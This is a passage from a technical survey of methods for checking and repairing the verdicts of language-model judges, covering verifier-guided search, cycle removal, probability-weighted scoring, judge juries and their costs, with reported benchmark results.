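Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested VerMCTS on 15 problems with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. Within a limit of 5,000 generated tokens, its success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of repeatedly sampling whole programs. Plain sampling solved none of the Coq problems within that limit. An MCTS that checked only finished programs did better than plain sampling but worse than VerMCTS. Four problems remained unsolved by any method.

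A pass is much less informative than a failure, because a valid partial program may be impossible to finish. A score of +1 is therefore only an upper bound on the program's value. Feedback can also come late, since Dafny can check only complete functions.

The checker also doesn't verify that the model proved the right property. A model asked to prove that a list has n copies of x might prove only that the list has length n. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore added a hidden second proof that works only if the model has proved the requested property. Somebody still has to write that property correctly, and it may not describe everything the user wants. One of their problems is to write a factorial function and prove that its result is always positive, but a function that always returns 1 also has this property.

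The counting problem has the same gap. A program that checks only the arithmetic would accept all three candidates, because 999 − 499 − 199 is 301 and 999 − 99 is 900. A program that tests every number below 1,000 would find the right answer only if its author had read the question correctly.

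## Repairing contradictory comparisons: cycle removal, graded verdicts and juries

Where no mechanical check exists, a developer can try to repair the judge's verdicts before using them. Some methods delete the verdicts that cause cycles. Others use the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts, weigh several judges against one another, or make more calls for each judgement. The six methods below were tested in evaluation or training, not in a search that has to return one answer, so their value in a search is partly inferred.

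### Deleting the verdicts that cause cycles

In the four-solution example from LLaMA-Berry, the judge's only error was to prefer d, the worst solution, to a, the best. Every cycle includes this verdict, so deleting it restores the correct order.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, turn this idea into a method called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR). They use it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from a judge's preferences among them. TCR has four steps:

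1. The judge compares every pair of answers and may declare a tie.
2. A sorting rule arranges the answers. It moves an answer with no losses to the front and an answer with no wins to the back. If there are none of either, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses.
3. The system deletes every verdict that contradicts this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

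Deleting only d's win over a gives solutions a, b, c and d rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Before the deletion, a and b had the same number of wins, as did c and d.

The method relies on multiple chains of comparisons contradicting an isolated error. The judge's verdict that d beats a conflicts with two chains, one in which a beats b and b beats d, and another in which a beats c and c beats d. Liu and colleagues simulated comparisons among 8 to 12 answers, with independent errors on 10% to 30% of pairs. On average, 85% of the verdicts the method deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

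Unlike repetition, removing cycles can correct an error that the judge makes on every call, provided such errors are scattered across pairs. The method approximates the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Braverman and Mossel had already analysed that ranking for errors that repetition can't fix. But the method can't detect a lone wrong verdict between two neighbours in the ranking, because it creates no cycle. In a search, that verdict may decide between the best two candidates.

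The sorting rule can also make mistakes when answers tie. In the example, a and b each have one more win than losses. If the rule takes b first, it deletes the correct verdict that a beats b, and b finishes on top. In the three-candidate cycle from the counting problem, all the answers tie. If the rule takes C first, it deletes B's win over C, gives the highest reward to 900 and hides the tie.

Liu and colleagues gave each judge sets of four answers from RewardBench 2 and counted the sets with at least one cycle. They report rates of 5% to 9%, with GPT-5.2 at 5.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 8.2%. A judge that chose at random for every pair would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets. These rates are shares of four-answer sets, so they aren't comparable with the AlpacaEval study's rates, which are shares of triples.

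The gains in training were small. Qwen3-14B scored 49.1% on Arena-Hard before training, 51.6% after training on plain win rates and 52.9% after training with TCR. In a second experiment with the same judge prompt, win rates gave 50.6% and TCR gave 51.8%, so TCR again led by just over one point. HodgeRank, an older method that fits a score to each answer without deleting any verdicts, reached 52.5%. That is 0.4 points below TCR, which is less than the typical variation of about one point between runs of either method. The results therefore give some support to resolving contradictions across the whole set, but little to deleting verdicts in particular.

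### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

A developer can apply the same kind of filter to a judge's training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models, asking about each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed. They looked for groups in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every answer to every other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by wins and kept only the verdicts that agreed with the ranking. This removed about 20% of the data, and they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest.

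| Average over five training sets | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a non-transitive group | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Agreement with human majority | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Correlation with human ranking of models | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The rates of intransitivity look high partly because of how they are measured. One reversed verdict can put every answer into one group, as d's win over a does in the four-solution example. A tie also makes groups larger because it links two answers in both directions.

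The filter made the judge more consistent. When Yu and colleagues instead removed a random 20% of the data, intransitivity stayed close to its level with all the data. But the filter raised agreement with humans by only 0.6 percentage points, or roughly four questions out of 650. With the training set on which intransitivity fell most, by 15.6 points, agreement with humans did not change.

### Using probabilities instead of verdicts

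A single verdict doesn't show how sure the judge was. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 60% probability of scoring 4. The remaining 40% is on 5 for the first answer and on 3 for the second. The most probable scores tie, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use this extra information to reduce two kinds of inconsistency:

- Score-comparison inconsistency means that the judge's separate scores disagree with its direct comparison. For example, A scores 3 and B scores 4, but the judge prefers A when it sees both. A tie in one and a winner in the other also counts.
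- Pairwise transitivity inconsistency means that A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, or that A ties with B and B ties with C but A does not tie with C.

TrustJudge has the judge score on a 100-point scale and averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For comparisons, it asks the judge in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome. If the judge favours A by 70% to 20% in one order and B by 50% to 40% in the other, with 10% for a tie each time, the usual rule records a tie because the two verdicts disagree. TrustJudge picks A, whose total is 1.1 against 0.7 for B. A variant keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

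The table compares TrustJudge with a five-point scale for scores and the usual tie rule for comparisons. A set of five answers counts as inconsistent if it contains any transitivity violation.

| Judge | Score-comparison conflicts | Inconsistent sets of five | Verdicts matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% → 29.15% | 54.69% → 17.76% | 72.06% → 78.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% → 23.75% | 37.03% → 8.46% | 75.67% → 81.68% |
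| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% → 14.89% | 15.22% → 4.40% | 80.42% → 81.61% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% → 22.60% | 24.33% → 6.01% | 78.67% → 81.51% |

Most of the original transitivity violations involved ties, and these aren't always mistakes. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and a judge can detect only differences above 0.5. It will correctly rank the third above the first and rate the other two pairs as ties, which counts as a violation. TrustJudge produces far fewer ties, so the number of violations would fall even if many of its new verdicts were wrong.

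The last column is better evidence, but it also favours a method that breaks ties, because a tie counts as wrong when the reference prefers one answer. If the old rule had tied on 10% of such pairs, settling them by coin toss would have raised accuracy on these pairs by about five points. The gains of 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.8 for GPT-4o are small enough for this effect to explain them.

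Wang and colleagues also used the finer scores to choose training examples for two small models. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length, were 1.4 and 1.7 points higher than when the training examples were chosen using the five-point scores.

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method, PairS, which uses the judge's probabilities to decide which comparisons to make. PairS is based on merge sort, which repeatedly combines two sorted lists by comparing their first items. Ranking 16 candidates this way takes at most 49 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120. However, the method relies on transitivity, and one wrong verdict can misplace several candidates.

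PairS therefore keeps both possible orders when the judge is unsure. If its published threshold uses natural logarithms, "unsure" means that the judge gives an order a probability between about 29% and 71%. PairS then favours the ranking with the highest product of probabilities over neighbouring pairs.

In a test on the coherence of summaries, GPT-3.5-turbo's correlation with human rankings was 0.32 when it scored each summary separately, 0.35 with plain merge sort and 0.42 when PairS kept both orders. GPT-4-turbo reached 0.53 with or without the extra orders, compared with 0.44 for separate scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo's preferences were transitive enough for plain sorting to work.

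### Weighing the members of a jury

Averaging the verdicts of several judges gives an erratic judge as much influence as a reliable one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, address this by extending the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, BT-σ, gives each candidate i a strength s_i and each judge k a value σ_k, which is larger for less reliable judges:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−((s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

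If candidate i is stronger than candidate j by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer i with probability 88%, and a judge with σ = 2 should prefer it with probability 62%. The method fits the strengths and σ values to all the judges' probabilities, without human labels. A judge's influence on the fit is proportional to 1/σ, so the judge with σ = 2 has a quarter of the other's influence.

Qian and colleagues tested a jury of eight open models, with about 3 to 9 billion parameters each, on summaries and dialogue replies. On SummEval, which has 16 summaries for each of 100 articles, averaging the judges' probabilities gave an average correlation with human rankings of 0.452, a Bradley-Terry fit with equal weights gave 0.494, and BT-σ gave 0.505. But Gemma-2-9B alone reached 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and an eighth of the calls. The jury is still useful to a developer without human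 labels, who wouldn't know in advance that Gemma was the best judge.

The σ values correlated more strongly with the judges' consistency than with their accuracy. Across the eight judges on SummEval, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with people. On the dialogue data, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.67.

The cycle rates probably include position bias. For one quality of the dialogue replies, the average rate was 0.44. Each dialogue has six replies, which form 20 triples, and if every pair has one winner, at most eight of those can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. The count therefore seems to use verdicts from before the correction for answer order, when two replies could each beat the other.

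### Searching over the judgement itself

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to judge whether a program is correct. Each node is one check on the program, such as whether it meets a particular kind of requirement. A path is a series of checks, and a majority vote over their results, together with one overall assessment, gives a verdict.

The search rewards a path when its verdict on the program agrees with the result of a simulated test. GPT-4o writes and checks the test cases before the search starts. At the end of each path, the judge works through the program line by line on three of these cases, seven times each, and takes the majority result for each case. The system treats the program as correct if it passes all three. After eight rounds, the system draws the final path at random, favouring those with higher rewards.

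With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B as the judge, accuracy on 100 competition-level problems from APPS, a set of programming tasks, rose from 41% to 80%. The starting point was unusually low, below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. For the other four judges, accuracy rose by 6 to 17 percentage points.

Much of DeepSeek's gain came from the simulated tests. Without tree search, a majority vote over the checks reached 54%. Tree search reached 65% when the rewards came from the judge's own agreement or self-assessment, and 78% when they came from the simulated tests. Some of that improvement may come from GPT-4o, which wrote the tests and is a different model from the judge.

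In rejection sampling, MCTS-Judge could decide which programs to accept, but its overall accuracy alone doesn't determine what share of the accepted programs would be correct. If it judged 80% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones correctly, and 20% of the generated programs were correct, only half of the accepted programs would be correct.

### Costs in judge calls

The table estimates how many judge calls each repair takes for 16 candidates, based on the published settings. A plain knockout takes 15.

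| Method | Judge calls for 16 candidates | Where its designers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| TCR | 120 | Training a generator |
| TrustJudge, scores | 16 | Evaluation and training |
| TrustJudge, comparisons | 240 | Evaluation |
| ELSPR | 240, after training the judge | Evaluation |
| PairS | Up to 49 with plain sorting, up to 120 with extra orders | Evaluation |
| BT-σ, eight judges | 1,920 | Evaluation |
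| MCTS-Judge | About 1,500 to 3,800 | Evaluation of programs |

TrustJudge needs no more calls than ordinary scoring or ordinary comparison in both orders. But TrustJudge, PairS and BT-σ all need the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. ELSPR needs many verdicts up front, because comparing 14 answers in both orders takes 182 verdicts per question. Its smallest training set has 14,560 verdicts before filtering.

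The range for MCTS-Judge depends on whether the system repeats the simulated tests in every round. It makes up to 72 checks per program, plus 21 simulated runs if it tests once or 168 if it tests in all eight rounds. Wang and colleagues report an average of 2,065 tokens per program, fewer than OpenAI's o1-preview used. That is hard to reconcile with these settings, because 21 simulated runs alone would average fewer than 100 tokens each. The figure may cover only the selected path.

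TCR needs 120 calls, which would let a knockout repeat each of its 15 matches eight times. Repetition is the better use of those calls if the judge's errors vary from call to call, but TCR is better if the judge repeats the same error whenever it sees a given pair and such errors are scattered across pairs.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

If a judge always preferred the longer answer, TCR would find no cycles to remove, ELSPR would keep all the judge's verdicts as training data, and PairS would produce the same ranking from any starting order. But the judge would still choose the wrong answer in the counting problem whenever it came with the longest explanation.

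Removing cycles can even make a biased judge's verdicts less accurate. Suppose that a, b, c and d are again in order from best to worst, but the worse solutions are longer. The judge prefers the longer solution in every pair except a and d, where it correctly chooses a because the difference in quality is so obvious. The five wrong verdicts are consistent with one another, so every cycle includes the one correct verdict. The smallest repair deletes that verdict and leaves the order d, c, b, a, which is the reverse of the true order.

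More accurate judging can also come with more cycles. Liu and colleagues tested four judge prompts for TCR:

| Judge prompt | Accuracy | Sets of four with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |

They explain that a cautious prompt produces more ties, which leaves fewer verdicts that could form a cycle. A judge that called every pair a tie would produce no cycles but would be useless for selection. In this case, choosing the prompt with the fewest cycles would have meant choosing the least accurate one.

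Liu and colleagues reply that training benefits from stability as well as accuracy. All three training methods they compared did better with P4 than with P2, but only by 0.6 to 1.0 points, about the variation between runs.

The PairS paper went further and proposed transitivity as a measure of a judge's ability. This may work as a rough guide among judges whose errors are mostly random, but a judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that juries have the same problem. If most of the judges prefer longer answers, BT-σ can carry that bias into the final ranking, and without reference labels nobody can tell whether the majority or the minority is right.

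A developer therefore needs an audit like Landesberg's to check whether a repair raises accuracy as well as consistency.

### Cycles with a reason behind them

Liu and colleagues' theory for TCR assumes that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mainly from random errors. The first assumption is safe for maths problems, since correct answers belong above incorrect ones, but there may be no single true ranking of essays or plans.

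*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no set of scores can represent a group's majority preferences when they form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox. Three criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and brevity, can produce a cycle just as three people's preferences can.

A judge can produce such a cycle without any randomness. The P2 prompt instructs the judge to pick the more accurate answer if the other has significant errors, and otherwise to weigh five criteria. Suppose a judge treats an accuracy gap of two points as significant and gives accuracy 30% of the weight when the gap is smaller:

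| Answer | Accuracy | Other criteria | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y on the weighted score, but X beats Z because X is two points more accurate. Deleting one of these verdicts would produce a ranking but hide a decision about how much accuracy should count.

Liu and colleagues accept that TCR may remove valid preferences when cycles have causes like this, but they argue that cycles still often point to unreliable verdicts. They suggest that future work check whether the same pattern recurs across samples or judges. Yu and colleagues note that human annotators agree only about 66% of the time on open-ended comparisons, so many of these tasks have no order that everyone accepts. They conclude that ambiguous comparisons make poor training data. But a judge trained without them may learn to give a definite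 order where people would disagree.

If a cycle persists when the comparisons are repeated, the cause could be a consistent error by the judge or a real conflict between criteria. To find out which, the developer can have the judge compare the answers on one criterion at a time, as in aspect voting. If each criterion gives a clear order but the orders differ, the developer or the user has to decide which criterion matters most.
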